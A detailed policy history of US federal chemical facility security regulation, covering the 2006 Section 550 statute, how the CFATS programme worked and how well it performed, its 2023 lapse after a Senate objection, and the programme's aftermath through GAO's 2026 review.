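The fear that federal officials would redesign factories may also have been exaggerated. When the Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost of Corzine's bill in October 2002, the EPA did not expect to use its powers under the bill to require new processes or materials. On that assumption, the office estimated that the bill would cost private companies less than $115 million a year. Companies could still reasonably worry that a later EPA might use those powers.

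In January 2006 GAO recommended that DHS and the EPA jointly study the advantages and disadvantages of safer technology. DHS disagreed. It believed that safer technology would generally shift risks without making plants more secure, a claim the study could have tested. It also worried about how its private partners would see the EPA's involvement.

### The administration moves, 2005–2006

Collins, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, held four hearings between April and July 2005. At the second, on 15 June, Robert Stephan of DHS announced that the new secretary, Michael Chertoff, had concluded that existing law was not enough to regulate the industry effectively. Joseph Lieberman, the committee's senior Democrat, asked how this differed from the Ridge–Whitman letter, which had produced nothing in almost three years.

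Stephan replied that the policy was the same but DHS had new evidence. In 2002 the ACC's Security Code was new, and nobody knew how widely companies would adopt it. DHS now knew that about 20 per cent of the industry's high-risk capacity was not covered by any measurable voluntary code. Stephan said he could not tell the President "with a straight face" that he knew what was happening in that part of the industry. DHS had also finished a method for comparing risks between plants, so it no longer had to ask for power over all of them.

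His figure also reflected well on the voluntary codes. They covered few of the 15,000 sites, but DHS estimated that they covered about four-fifths of the capacity that worried it most. The case for a law rested on the fifth they missed and on DHS's inability to check the other four-fifths.

The ports law gave Congress a working model. The Coast Guard had approved security plans for around 300 waterfront chemical plants, and about 50 operators had chosen to comply through the ACC's programme. Since July 2004 the Coast Guard had restricted or suspended operations at 45 facilities of all kinds. It had shut down 32 of them, including three chemical plants. Industry witnesses still praised the arrangement. Asked whether DHS should have the same power, Bob Slaughter of the refiners' association said any regulator had to have "ultimate authority to enforce its requirements".

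Collins and Lieberman introduced their bill, S. 2145, on 19 December 2005. In a speech on 21 March 2006, at an event the ACC co-sponsored, Chertoff called for a law that year. The President requested $10 million in his budget to set up a chemical security office, and in a strategy issued in May, DHS called the lack of regulatory power "a serious impediment".

### State law and New Jersey

In November 2005, before Congress had acted, New Jersey became the first state to require chemical plants to meet security standards. The more hazardous plants also had to review whether safer chemicals or processes were practicable, but they did not have to switch. Corzine, who had sponsored the first federal bill, left the Senate in January 2006 to become governor of New Jersey, the state with the most to lose if a federal law overrode its rules.

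All three industry witnesses at the hearing on 13 July 2005 had asked for preemption. Martin Durbin of the ACC wanted a national programme in place of an "incomplete patchwork of potentially conflicting State efforts". Without one, a company with plants in ten states would have to follow ten sets of rules. Preemption would also have ended any state requirement on safer technology, so the two disputes were hard to separate.

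Supporters of state rules argued that the danger varies from place to place. A standard that suits a plant in open country may be too weak for one beside a New Jersey suburb. They also argued that a state could act while Congress debated. Corzine's bill had not overridden state law. The Collins–Lieberman bill let states set stricter rules unless a rule actually conflicted with the federal one. A state order to review safer chemicals would normally be allowed, because a plant could do the review and still meet the federal standard.

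The Senate committee reported S. 2145 on 26 June 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Proposals To Enhance Chemical Facility Security*. Three days later a House subcommittee held a hearing on a similar bill, H.R. 5695 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *H.R. 5695, Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Act of 2006*, 2007), which the House committee also reported. Congress then put elements of both bills into the act that funded DHS for the coming year, which President Bush signed on 4 October. A deal that moved away from requiring safer technology had ended the deadlock, according to the law firm Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *The Broad Reach of Chemical Security Regulations*. Congress has to fund the department every year, so a provision in the funding act did not have to pass the Senate on its own.

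### Section 550, clause by clause

The provision, Section 550, runs to about two pages. On the main disputes it compares with the earlier bills as follows.

| | Corzine's bill (2002) | Collins–Lieberman bill (2006) | Section 550 (2006) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | EPA, consulting homeland security officials | DHS | DHS |
| Safer technology | Part of every plan, where practicable | One permitted way to meet the standard | DHS may not reject a plan for lacking it |
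| Stricter state rules | Untouched | Allowed unless in actual conflict | Not mentioned |
| Sanctions | Civil and criminal penalties | Civil and criminal penalties, closure | Civil penalties, closure |

**Clause (a)** contains most of the bargain. It confirmed DHS as the regulator and gave it six months to issue rules. The rules had to be performance standards and cover only sites that, in the secretary's discretion, "present high levels of security risk". This dropped the 2002 idea of regulating all 15,000 sites. The full text is in the Department of Homeland Security's *Authorizing Statute for the Chemical Facility Anti-terrorism Standards Regulations*.

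The same clause addressed safer technology by barring DHS from rejecting a plan because of "the presence or absence of a particular security measure". DHS could not turn down a plan to protect chlorine with guards and barriers because the plant had not switched to bleach. It could turn the plan down if the guards and barriers failed to meet the standard, and the owner might then find that bleach was the cheapest way to comply. The Congressional Research Service noted that the law left open whether plants should at least have to consider safer technology.

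Clause (a) also let DHS accept a private security programme that met its requirements, a route that Corzine's bill had closed. And it exempted five groups of sites:

- facilities under the ports law
- public water systems
- sewage treatment works
- sites belonging to the Departments of Defense and Energy
- sites under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Ports and nuclear sites already had security regulators, but the 2002 law only required water utilities to assess their weak points, not to fix them, and no comparable law covered sewage works. The exemptions excluded many of the sites where, according to Andress's evidence, safer chemicals had already proved practical. The Center for Public Integrity later counted about 2,400 exempt water treatment facilities and reported that most oil refineries were also exempt.

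**Clause (c)** kept assessments and plans secret. DHS could share them with state and local officials who had security clearances, and in enforcement proceedings the documents were protected like classified material. Few people wanted a plant's weak points published, and Corzine's bill would have kept them secret too. Unlike Section 550, however, his bill would have given neighbours the right to find out whether a plant had complied with the law.

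Clauses (d), (e) and (g) covered enforcement. DHS had to inspect sites. If one fell short, the department had to explain the problem in writing, offer to discuss it and then order the company to comply by a deadline. A company faced a civil penalty only if it disobeyed that order, and DHS could close the site if it still did not comply. Only DHS could sue an owner to enforce the law, so neighbours had to rely on the department to act.

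Clause (f) preserved other federal laws on chemicals, so the EPA kept whatever power it had under the Clean Air Act. Whitman could therefore still press the agency to use its general duty power years later.

**Clause (b)** set the whole authority to expire after three years, on 4 October 2009. This sunset let each side accept a law it disliked, because Congress would have to return to the subject soon. Congress first postponed the expiry by a year, to October 2010.

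The federal law at first did not say whether it overrode state law. This silence did not protect state rules, because courts can find that a federal scheme overrides them by implication. In April 2007, DHS issued rules that claimed to override state laws that hindered them. Congress responded in the funding act for fiscal year 2008 by adding clause (h), which lets states adopt and enforce stricter security rules for chemical plants unless there is "an actual conflict" with the federal law. The clause matched the position that Collins and Lieberman had taken in 2006 and allowed New Jersey to keep its reviews.

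## The federal chemical security programme, 2007–2023

DHS published the rules that Section 550 called for, known as CFATS, on 9 April 2007. They took effect in June, except for the list of chemicals, which followed in November. Unlike the ACC's verifiers, the government's inspectors had to judge whether a company's security measures were good enough. Doing this for thousands of very different sites took DHS most of a decade.

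### One chlorine site, from first report to fine

A small factory on the edge of a town might keep two one-ton containers of chlorine, each feeding a separate production line. eCFR's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007), the government's online text of the rules, sets out the procedure the owner would have faced.

The owner would start with the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) list of 322 chemicals. DHS's *Appendix to Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007) gives two reasons for including chlorine. A cloud of it could poison people nearby, so a site with 2,500 pounds or more had to report to DHS. Thieves could also steal it and use it as a weapon, so a site with 500 pounds or more in transportable containers had to report too. The factory's 4,000 pounds exceeds both thresholds.

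The EPA's accident rules also set a threshold of 2,500 pounds for chlorine, but they count each process separately, and neither production line holds that much. DHS added up all the chlorine on the site, because attackers could breach several containers at once. The factory would therefore need no EPA accident plan for its chlorine but would still have to report to DHS.

The owner had 60 days to complete the first report, an online survey called the Top-Screen, which covered the chemicals the site held, their quantities and how the site stored them. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) reports that by February 2018 DHS had assessed 29,195 sites under its revised method and classed 3,500 of them, or 12 per cent, as high-risk. The other sites had no further duties unless their chemicals changed. If an owner failed to report, DHS could presume that the site was high-risk and order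 a report.

Suppose DHS decides that the factory is high-risk and provisionally puts it in Tier 3 of four, where Tier 1 is the highest risk. The owner has 90 days to send in a vulnerability assessment. The assessment describes what attackers might target, who they might be (including employees), where the site is weak, how well its existing security works and what could improve it. DHS uses it to confirm or change the tier.

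The owner then has 120 days to write a site security plan. The plan must address every weakness identified in the assessment and show how the factory will meet whichever of the 18 performance standards apply to it.

| Purpose | Standards |
|---|---|
| Keep attackers out | Secure the perimeter; secure critical areas; control access; deter, detect and delay attacks |
| Protect chemicals and control systems | Secure shipping, receipt and storage; deter theft; deter insider sabotage; deter cyber sabotage |
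| Prepare people and equipment | Rehearse an emergency plan; maintain alarms and monitoring; train staff; check backgrounds |
| React to threats | Raise protection when the threat rises; address specific threats that DHS identifies; report serious incidents; investigate incidents and suspicious activity |
| Manage security | Put named officials in charge; keep records |

The standard on delay required enough time between the detection of an attack and its success for someone to respond. A plan would fail if the police needed ten minutes to arrive and an intruder could cut through the fence and open a valve in five. The owner could add a locked cage, hire a guard or stop using chlorine, but DHS could not insist on any one of these. It expected more protection from sites in higher tiers.

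DHS approved plans in two steps. Staff first read the plan and, if it looked adequate, sent a letter of authorisation. Inspectors then visited to check that the plan was accurate and the measures sufficient, and DHS approved the plan only after this visit. If a plan fell short, DHS had to explain why in writing and let the owner try again.

After approval, the factory would audit itself every year and receive regular compliance inspections, normally with 24 hours' notice. GAO staff accompanied inspectors on two of these visits. The inspectors tried key cards on doors, looked for gaps in fences and asked local police and firefighters whether they had received the site's emergency plan.

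If inspectors found that a promised alarm was missing, DHS would notify the owner and offer help. If that failed, it could issue an order with a deadline. The owner had seven days to contest the order, and a DHS lawyer who had played no part in investigating or prosecuting the case would rule on it. DHS had to prove its facts, and the order was normally on hold until the lawyer ruled. If the owner then ignored the order, DHS could close the site. It could also fine the owner up to $25,000 a day in the programme's early years, and up to $41,093 a day by 2023.

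### How DHS assigned tiers

A site's tier was supposed to reflect how much harm an attack would do, how easily it could succeed and how likely anyone was to try. In *Key GAO Findings and Recommendations (2012-2019)*, GAO's Nathan Anderson (2019) explained to the Senate that DHS's first method did this badly. DHS looked mainly at how many people an attack might kill or injure and left out economic damage, which its own rules told it to consider. It also treated every site as equally vulnerable, whether the site had armed guards or an open gate. DHS used no threat information for the 90 per cent of high-risk sites where the concern was theft, and five-year-old information for the other 10 per cent.

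The data companies gave DHS contained many errors. Sites with toxic chemicals had to calculate how far a dangerous cloud would spread, and DHS did not check the results. GAO redid the calculation for a random sample of 475 of the 36,811 sites that had reported by January 2015, and estimated that 4,173 sites had given the wrong distance (margin of error 2,798 to 5,822). If a company understated the distance, DHS could place its site in too low a tier, or in none.

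DHS replaced the method in October 2016. It began to model the clouds itself, added an estimate of economic losses and had staff check nearly all the reports by hand. By February 2018, staff had sent back 1,956 reports.

Under the new method, 1,345 sites moved to another tier, 430 dropped out of the programme, and DHS classed 889 as high-risk for the first time, according to GAO. These figures imply that only about 1,000 of the roughly 2,800 sites already in a tier stayed in the same one. Some sites had changed what they stored, but DHS also attributed the new tiering partly to its better modelling. The old method had therefore probably left many high-risk sites without any security requirements while DHS spent scarce inspection time on less dangerous ones.

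### The slow start

DHS did not begin compliance inspections until September 2013, more than six years after it issued the rules. The reasons started to come out in late 2011, when the press obtained an internal report on management and staffing problems in the DHS division that ran CFATS. Rand Beers, the under secretary responsible for the division, had started the review. *More Problems at ISCD* (2011), a post on the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News, said many of the problems would not be news to regular readers because the blog had been writing about some of them for almost a year.

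At a U.S. House hearing in 2012, the chairman complained of "widespread mismanagement" and of failures in training and recruitment. By then companies had submitted about 4,200 site security plans.

In April 2013 GAO estimated that DHS would need another seven to nine years to get through the roughly 3,120 plans it had not yet begun to review, a rate of about 350 to 450 a year. GAO thought that fully implementing the programme, including compliance inspections, would take eight to ten years. DHS managers considered their original review process slow and too complicated.

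The sunset in Section 550 made things worse by leaving the programme dependent on Congress's annual funding bills for eight years. At the House Committee on Homeland Security's 2019 hearing, *Securing Our Nation's Chemical Facilities*, the chair, Bennie Thompson, said that DHS had struggled to keep staff and make long-term policy, while companies did not know whether the rules would apply the following year. This is a fair explanation for some of the delay, but it does not explain why DHS left companies' figures unchecked or treated all sites as equally vulnerable.

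### The explosion at West, Texas

On 17 April 2013 a fire broke out at a fertiliser storage and distribution plant in the town of West, Texas, and about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded. The blast killed 15 people, 12 of them first responders, and injured more than 260. It destroyed or badly damaged 193 homes. Ammonium nitrate was on the CFATS list, but the plant had never reported to DHS.

It was not the only one. More than 1,300 sites had told DHS that they held ammonium nitrate, but GAO found others in state records from Texas and Alabama that had not. Some of these had no duty to report. DHS had, for example, indefinitely postponed the deadline for farms and other growers in January 2008. Others may have failed to comply. After GAO recommended better data sharing, DHS compared its records with those of the EPA and the states. By July 2015 it had found about 1,000 more sites that should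 have reported, as Anderson told the Senate. The rules relied on companies to report themselves, and for eight years DHS had no good way of identifying those that hadn't.

It is less certain whether a report to DHS would have saved lives at West, because CFATS aimed to prevent terrorist attacks, not fires. But Thompson, a former volunteer firefighter, argued in 2019 that the men who died would have approached the fire differently if they had known what was inside the plant.

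Even if DHS had had the information, the firefighters might not have seen it. In 2018, five years after the explosion, GAO interviewed 15 local emergency planning committees in areas with many high-risk sites. Thirteen had no access to the CFATS data on DHS's secure website. Nationwide, only 14 local accounts had access to information on which chemicals a site held and in what quantities.

Local planners relied instead on a separate federal inventory, which might leave out more than 200 of the CFATS chemicals. About a third of high-risk sites held at least one of these 200-plus chemicals. One is aluminium powder, which gives off flammable gas when it touches water, so firefighters who sprayed water on burning powder would feed the fire.

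### The 2014 Act and the recovery

In December 2014 Congress passed the CFATS Act, which authorised the programme for four years instead of renewing it yearly. The Act also created a faster approval route for sites in Tiers 3 and 4, which the imaginary chlorine factory could have used. A site could adopt specific security measures from a DHS list, and DHS would review the plan on paper, without visiting the site, before approving it. This was in effect a prescriptive standard, and Congress expected it to help small companies that lacked the staff to design their own security.

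By June 2018 only 18 of the 3,152 eligible sites had chosen the faster route. DHS officials suggested that some companies found the listed measures too strict, and that others wanted the inspection because they learned something useful about their security from it. Both reasons would count in favour of performance standards. But the officials also said that most eligible sites had already submitted an ordinary plan before the new route opened in June 2015, so the low take-up is weak evidence of which kind of rule companies prefer.

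The main programme recovered well. DHS cleared its backlog of plans by December 2016, at least three years earlier than GAO had estimated in 2013. Compliance inspections also rose, from 50 in fiscal year 2014 to 155 in 2015, 1,052 in 2016 and 1,571 in 2017. GAO counted another 725 by May 2018, for a total of 3,553.

David Wulf, who ran the programme, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the stability of long-term authority had driven this progress. That stability probably helped with inspections, most of which came later, but plan approvals had picked up sooner. By April 2015, four months after the Act, 1,727 sites had approved plans, and DHS must have done much of that work under the old yearly renewals. DHS officials gave GAO other reasons for the faster approvals, including a more efficient review process and a new case management system.

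DHS rarely used its power to punish. In those 3,553 inspections it issued two corrective orders, both to Tier 4 sites. One site's plan described a chain-link fence and an alarm on the gate of the cage that held its chemicals, and inspectors found neither. Both sites later complied. From fiscal year 2015, DHS also issued five orders to four sites that had not submitted a first report or an acceptable plan. The penalties totalled $38,691.88, less than the 2023 maximum daily penalty for one site.

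GAO found that nearly half of the first 83 sites to go through a compliance inspection were not fully complying with their plans, and DHS had penalised none of them. Officials said that working with companies was more productive than fining them. They may have been right. Company representatives later told GAO that they could discuss their weak points openly with their DHS contacts because they did not fear sanctions. But a regulator that hardly ever issues an order needs some other way to make sure that companies follow their plans. In 2015 DHS had no written procedure for dealing with sites that missed the deadlines in their plans, and it wrote one after GAO recommended it.

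### Burden, duplication and outdated guidance

Companies began to complain about the burden before DHS had finished its list of chemicals. The draft list would have required a report from anyone who held any amount of certain substances. Universities and industrial laboratories objected, and DHS agreed to ignore laboratory quantities of chemicals whose only danger was a release on site. It also raised the reporting threshold for propane from a proposed 7,500 pounds to 60,000, which spared restaurants and most farms.

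The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also made an exception for chlorine. Its usual formula for theft thresholds gave 45 pounds for a gas that toxic, less than half a standard cylinder. DHS set the threshold at 500 pounds instead. It argued that smaller amounts were unlikely to do significant harm, but also admitted that a 45-pound threshold would burden many manufacturers and be hard to enforce. The final figure was therefore partly a judgement about how many sites DHS could handle.

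Other complaints were about duplication. Explosives already came under several safety rules, and in 1998 the EPA had dropped them from its accident programme for that reason. DHS put them on its own list anyway, replying that the EPA had considered accidents, while DHS had to consider deliberate attacks. The first version of the online system also made companies enter the same information several times, until a new version in 2016 carried their answers over from one form to the next.

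By 2018 industry opinion was fairly favourable. Seven of the 11 trade associations that GAO interviewed said that inspections had improved, but three complained that inspectors applied the standards inconsistently. DHS replied that different sites need different measures. For example, an inspector might excuse a large campus from building a perimeter fence, which could look like favouritism to another company. GAO accepted that this flexibility might explain some of the inconsistency. The explanation does not rule out two inspectors disagreeing about the same site.

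Performance standards are supposed to age better than prescriptive ones, because the goal stays the same while the means change. The CFATS standard requiring companies to deter cyber sabotage is as valid now as in 2007. But companies and inspectors relied on DHS's guidance to judge what was enough to meet it, and GAO found in 2020 that the cybersecurity part of that guidance was more than a decade old. DHS had also promised in 2007 to update its list of chemicals periodically, and it asked the public for suggestions in 2014, but by July 2018 it had not changed the list.

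### Checking staff against the terrorist watchlist

One of the 18 standards required background checks on employees and on visitors who could enter sensitive areas unescorted. Companies could themselves check identities, criminal records and the right to work, but they needed the government to check for terrorist ties because only it has access to its terrorist watchlist. DHS began offering this check to Tiers 1 and 2 in December 2015 and extended it to all high-risk sites in July 2019, twelve years after the rules came out.

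A company could choose between four methods:

- It could send names and dates of birth to DHS, which compared them with the watchlist.
- It could rely on another DHS programme that had already vetted the person, such as the one for drivers who carry hazardous materials.
- It could electronically verify a Transportation Worker Identification Credential, a federal identity card with biometric data such as fingerprints.
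- It could look at a badge from any federal programme that regularly vets people for terrorist ties. DHS warned that this offered less security, since a guard may not notice that a badge is fake or that the issuer has cancelled it.

DHS checked about 500,000 people against the watchlist and found 13 who were on it, according to a letter from DHS that GAO published in September 2026. That is about one in 38,000. The checks cost DHS around $500,000 a year for about eight years, or roughly $8 per person and $300,000 per match, not counting what companies spent.

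The value of those 13 matches is hard to judge. The watchlist contains people whom the government has linked to terrorism, but being on it does not prove that someone planned to attack a plant. DHS did not say in its letter whether any of the 13 posed a real danger. The check may also have discouraged some people from applying for jobs at these sites, and they would not appear in the figures. At $8 a person, the check was not expensive given the harm that one insider with access to a toxic chemical could do.

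### Whether the programme made plants safer

Wulf told Congress in February 2019 that high-risk sites had improved their security by 55 per cent on average "as a direct result of CFATS". DHS later put the figure at nearly 60 per cent. The number almost certainly comes from a DHS scoring system rather than a measurement of safety. DHS began to develop the system in 2016, and GAO described it six months before Wulf spoke.

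DHS gave points for the security measures in a site's plan. A metal fence, for example, could earn a different number of points from a vinyl one. DHS grouped the measures under five headings (detection, delay, response, cybersecurity and management) and combined the points into a single score. It scored each site twice, once on the first plan the company submitted and again after inspecting the site and approving the final plan. If a site's score rose from 40 to 62, DHS counted that as a 55 per cent increase in security.

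This percentage depends heavily on how DHS awarded the points. The same 22-point gain would be an increase of only 37 per cent for a site that started at 60. The total can also hide a serious weakness, since a site might gain points for better cameras and training while a lorry could still drive up to its chlorine tank.

Measuring improvement from a company's first plan is also a problem. A company that left some of its existing security out of that plan, and added it after DHS asked questions, would seem to have improved without buying anything. If a company built a new fence before submitting its first plan, the fence would not count as an improvement. The first error overstates improvement and the second understates it, and nobody knows which is larger.

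The score also cannot show that CFATS caused the improvement. King and Lenox could test the effect of Responsible Care because they had emissions data for both members and non-members. DHS collected security plans only from high-risk sites, so it had no comparable group outside the programme. Some companies in the programme also belonged to the ACC and would have had to spend money on security anyway.

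GAO concluded in 2018 that the score did not measure any reduction in a site's vulnerability to attack. DHS officials said they had designed the score to measure increases in security rather than reductions in risk, and that it was hard to establish how vulnerable a site had been before it joined the programme. GAO suggested using the vulnerability assessments that companies already had to submit as a baseline. DHS accepted the recommendation and showed GAO two new measures in May 2019, but Anderson still listed the work as unfinished that June.

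The more convincing evidence comes from inspectors, who found alarm systems that nobody was monitoring, hazardous chemicals with the wrong labels and staff without full background checks. A company's own paperwork could easily miss these faults, and correcting them must have made at least some attacks harder.

Thompson also said in 2019 that the country had half as many high-risk sites as in 2007. Removing a dangerous chemical from a site improves security more reliably than any fence does, but some of the decline in high-risk sites may reflect changes in how DHS classified them, and some of the chemicals may have moved elsewhere.

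DHS's inspection and enforcement records might once have supported a better answer. But when GAO asked to review them for its 2026 report, CISA no longer kept them in a readily accessible form, and GAO judged the data too unreliable to use.

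## What happened after the chemical rules lapsed in 2023

CFATS's authority was due to run out on 27 July 2023, and that week the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it by two years. The one opponent was Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, according to HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*.

The House bill replaced "2023" with "2025" in the existing law and changed nothing else. Democrats on the homeland security committee had offered ten amendments, on matters such as training inspectors and sharing information with first responders. In the debate (*Protecting and Securing Chemical Facilities from Terrorist Attacks Act of 2023*, Congressional Record, 2023), Donald Payne Jr. of New Jersey complained that Republicans had rejected them for fear that any change would cause trouble in the Senate. The committee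 had approved the bill only a week before the deadline.

On 26 July Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that lets a bill pass at once if no senator objects. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. The Senate could still have considered the bill in the ordinary way, but that takes floor time, and senators were about to leave for their summer recess.

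Paul said he favoured standards against terrorism, but he objected that the Senate was renewing the programme without a hearing on whether it worked (Congressional Record, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2023). He argued that plants had fences before 2001 because their insurers insisted on them, and that owners would keep protecting their investments without a law. He said compliance was expensive, and he thought big companies often liked regulation because it kept smaller ones out. He also said that the government had to pay for its side of the programme while more than $31 trillion in debt, and that GAO had found much of the programme duplicative.

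Paul then offered to let the bill pass if the Senate attached his Duplication Scoring Act, which would have every new bill checked for overlap with existing federal programmes. Peters's committee had approved that act earlier in the year, but Peters said other committees had concerns about it, and he refused to let CFATS depend on "a completely unrelated bill". Paul then blocked the extension.

The complaint about hearings was fair, since Payne himself said the programme had "longstanding, well-documented issues" and the House had just voted to extend it without fixing any of them. The insurance argument is weaker. An insurer that covers a $100 million plant has good reason to demand a fence, but the case for CFATS rested on harm to people outside the plant, and the owner might never pay for much of that harm.

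Paul's claim about duplication went further than the evidence. In 2021, GAO compared CFATS with eight other federal programmes and found that six had some requirements that overlapped with CFATS for certain sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). GAO also found possible gaps at sites the law exempted from CFATS. Those findings support trimming some requirements and perhaps extending others.

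Paul could end CFATS by himself only because the law had a sunset clause. It was going to expire the next day unless Congress acted, so he only had to block quick passage of an extension. To repeal a permanent law, he would have needed majorities in both chambers.

### What stopped and what replaced it

CISA's inspectors learned on Friday 28 July that they could no longer process reports or deal with emails about CFATS. The agency cancelled the inspections it had planned and closed the website through which companies submitted names for checking.

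| | Before the lapse | After the lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Sites had to report listed chemicals above set amounts | No duty to report to CISA |
| Security plans | CISA could enforce them | Owners could keep, change or drop them |
| Inspections | About 160 a month | Visits only at the owner's request |
| Watchlist checks | About 9,000 names a month | None through CISA |

The monthly figures come from *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (Murray, 2023), a post by the head of CISA's chemical security work. The lapse also halted a plan to update the programme's physical and cybersecurity standards. That update would have addressed one of GAO's older criticisms.

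Waterfront plants still had to meet Coast Guard rules, and ACC members still had to follow their association's code. But for most of the roughly 3,200 high-risk sites, security against terrorism was again up to the owner. CISA asked these sites to keep their protections in place.

CISA also offered chemical facilities ChemLock, a free voluntary programme it had started as a pilot in 2021. Any site with dangerous chemicals could ask for an on-site assessment, staff training, written guidance or help running an emergency exercise. The roughly 100 CFATS inspectors moved to this work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*.

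Murray called ChemLock "in no way a replacement for CFATS". It could provide much of the advice that came with a CFATS inspection, but only to owners who asked for it, and CISA no longer had a reliable way to find out which sites had acquired dangerous chemicals.

Voluntary programmes may also work less well without binding rules. The Congressional Research Service observed that regulation can push companies into voluntary schemes, especially when these make compliance cheaper. Its example was offshore oil and gas, which is regulated under the ports security law and cooperates voluntarily with government more than some less regulated parts of the industry do. By that reasoning, ChemLock became less attractive to companies when the chemical rules lapsed and left it as the main programme.

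Four months into the lapse, Murray estimated that at least 200 more sites had acquired dangerous chemicals and that companies had not checked about 36,000 people against a watchlist before deciding whether to give them access. Before the lapse, more than a third of CFATS inspections had found a security gap, so hundreds of gaps had probably gone unnoticed since.

She also wrote that CISA would "likely" have found someone on the watchlist in those four months. At the programme's overall rate of about one match in 38,000 people, 36,000 checks would produce 0.95 matches on average and a roughly 60 per cent chance of at least one, so "likely" is about right. All these figures are projections from past rates, and they come from an agency that was asking Congress to restore its powers.

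The estimate about inspections is the most persuasive. After a decade of binding rules, inspectors were still finding gaps at a third of their visits, and owners seem unlikely to find all such gaps themselves once the visits stopped.

### Attempts to revive the programme

Peters and James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, were still negotiating with Paul's office on the day the authority expired. Paul said "we'll see" when asked about a later renewal.

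Supporters then tried to revive CFATS by attaching it to bills that Congress more or less had to pass, which is how Congress had created the programme in 2006. By July 2024 they had filed amendments to House bills on defence policy, aid to Israel and funding for two departments, and to a Senate bill on aviation. SOCMA (2024), a trade association for speciality chemical makers, listed these attempts in a letter to Senate leaders that 14 other organisations signed.

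Most of the obstacles were procedural. Scott Jensen of the ACC said that the Senate had allowed very few additions to the aviation bill. In June 2024 the House Rules Committee did not allow a vote on a two-year extension proposed by Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, although it had 22 cosponsors, HSToday reported. Congress had funded the programme until the end of September 2024, so money was not yet an obstacle. Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican who now chairs the House homeland security committee, proposed keeping $70 million available for it until September 2026 in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 118–38* (2024).

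In its letter, SOCMA asked for an extension of the programme to be added to the Senate's own defence bill. That extension would have lasted only until 1 October 2026, so even if it had passed, supporters would have needed another renewal by now. None of these efforts restored the programme, and GAO still described it as discontinued in September 2026.

*Reader Comment* (2026), a post on the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News, argued in January that rebuilding CFATS would be difficult both in Congress and at CISA, and that Congress might instead give an improved ChemLock a formal legal basis while keeping it voluntary.

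### The intrusion of January 2024

CISA still held the information companies had submitted under CFATS. On 26 January 2024, six months after the lapse, it noticed suspicious activity on an Ivanti remote-access device that served the system holding this information. An intruder had installed a web shell, a hidden program for running commands remotely, and used it several times over two days.

The system contained companies' reports on their chemicals, their vulnerability assessments and security plans, and personal details of people they had submitted for watchlist checks. CISA (2024) told companies that it had found no sign that the intruder had got past the Ivanti device or taken any data. The data were encrypted, and the intruder's access did not extend to the keys. That makes a serious leak less likely, but CISA did not rule out that someone had seen the files.

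The public first heard of the intrusion from a press report in March, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*. CISA's letter to companies is dated 20 June, nearly five months after the discovery. Many of the people affected were harder to reach because CISA had never had permission to collect the addresses of those it checked. It asked companies to pass on the warning or supply contact details, but they were free to refuse, and CISA offered no compensation for the work.

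The break-in exploited a weakness in a commercial product and was not caused by the lapse. But it exposed a risk of mandatory reporting that was discussed mainly as a matter of secrecy laws in the debates of 2001 to 2006. To check thousands of plants, the government had gathered descriptions of their weak points in one place, and these remained a target after the programme that used them had ended.

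### GAO's study of the aftermath

GAO examined the state of chemical security between February 2025 and September 2026. Its staff interviewed CISA officials, the industry's coordinating council, three trade associations and six companies, and visited five plants. GAO chose companies that were willing to talk from the list of former high-risk sites, partly because they were near its staff or CISA had recommended them. It warned that their views could not be generalized to the whole industry. The three associations had signed the 2024 letter asking for CFATS to be reinstated, so they could be expected to regret its loss.

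At the end of September 2024, CISA had 214 people working on the chemical sector and had filled 96 per cent of the authorised posts. A year later it had 52 people and had filled a quarter of its posts, not counting people on leave who were due to depart by the end of 2025. The division that analyses intelligence and coordinates with companies shrank most, from 143 people to 24.

CISA kept nearly all its chemical staff for 14 months after it lost the power to regulate. Staff numbers fell in 2025, when the administration was cutting the federal workforce generally, but the lapse probably made these jobs easier to cut. In its 2026 budget proposal, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News, the administration gave the end of CFATS as one reason to reduce the number of inspectors and proposed eliminating ChemLock.

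ChemLock, the voluntary replacement for the rules, survived but lost most of its direct contact with plants within about two years of taking over. CISA officials told GAO that they had ended most on-site assessments and no longer had inspectors supporting individual plants, though they still offered training and cybersecurity guidance. They had also cut back their help with cyber incidents.

Companies said they no longer knew whom to call. One described an illegal campfire outside its plant that had spread to the perimeter fence. Its CISA contact had brought in the police, the fire service, a hazardous materials team, social services and the railway company that owned the land next door. The company said it would not have known how to arrange this alone. This is one account from a company that liked the programme, but the help it describes was never part of the 18 standards, and written guidance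 can't easily replace it.

Everyone GAO interviewed in the industry named the end of watchlist checks as the biggest problem since the lapse, and CISA officials agreed that the loss of these checks left a significant risk. Because companies cannot consult the watchlist themselves, GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer checks voluntarily and ask Congress for new powers if it needed them.

DHS refused in August 2026, citing legal, privacy and cost problems. Some of these problems are real. A voluntary scheme might attract far more sites than CFATS covered, and the 2024 intrusion showed the danger of collecting personal data. GAO replied that CISA could limit who took part, and that companies might again rely on other federal programmes that already vet people. CISA would then presumably need to collect less data itself.

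DHS said its existing help, including ChemLock, met the purpose of the recommendation, and asked GAO to record the recommendation as "closed as implemented". That help includes advice on insider threats but no watchlist checks. GAO has left the recommendation open.

### Whether plants are less secure

Paul predicted in 2023 that "nobody will notice" the end of the rules. "You think they're going to run out and tear down their fence," he asked Bloomberg Government. He was probably right about the fences, since removing one costs money and saves little. But plants also need people to watch the cameras, repair equipment and respond to alarms. The Congressional Research Service expected that owners might stop paying for this work if they thought it unnecessary or too expensive. Without it, a plant could be much easier to rob even if it looked the same from the road.

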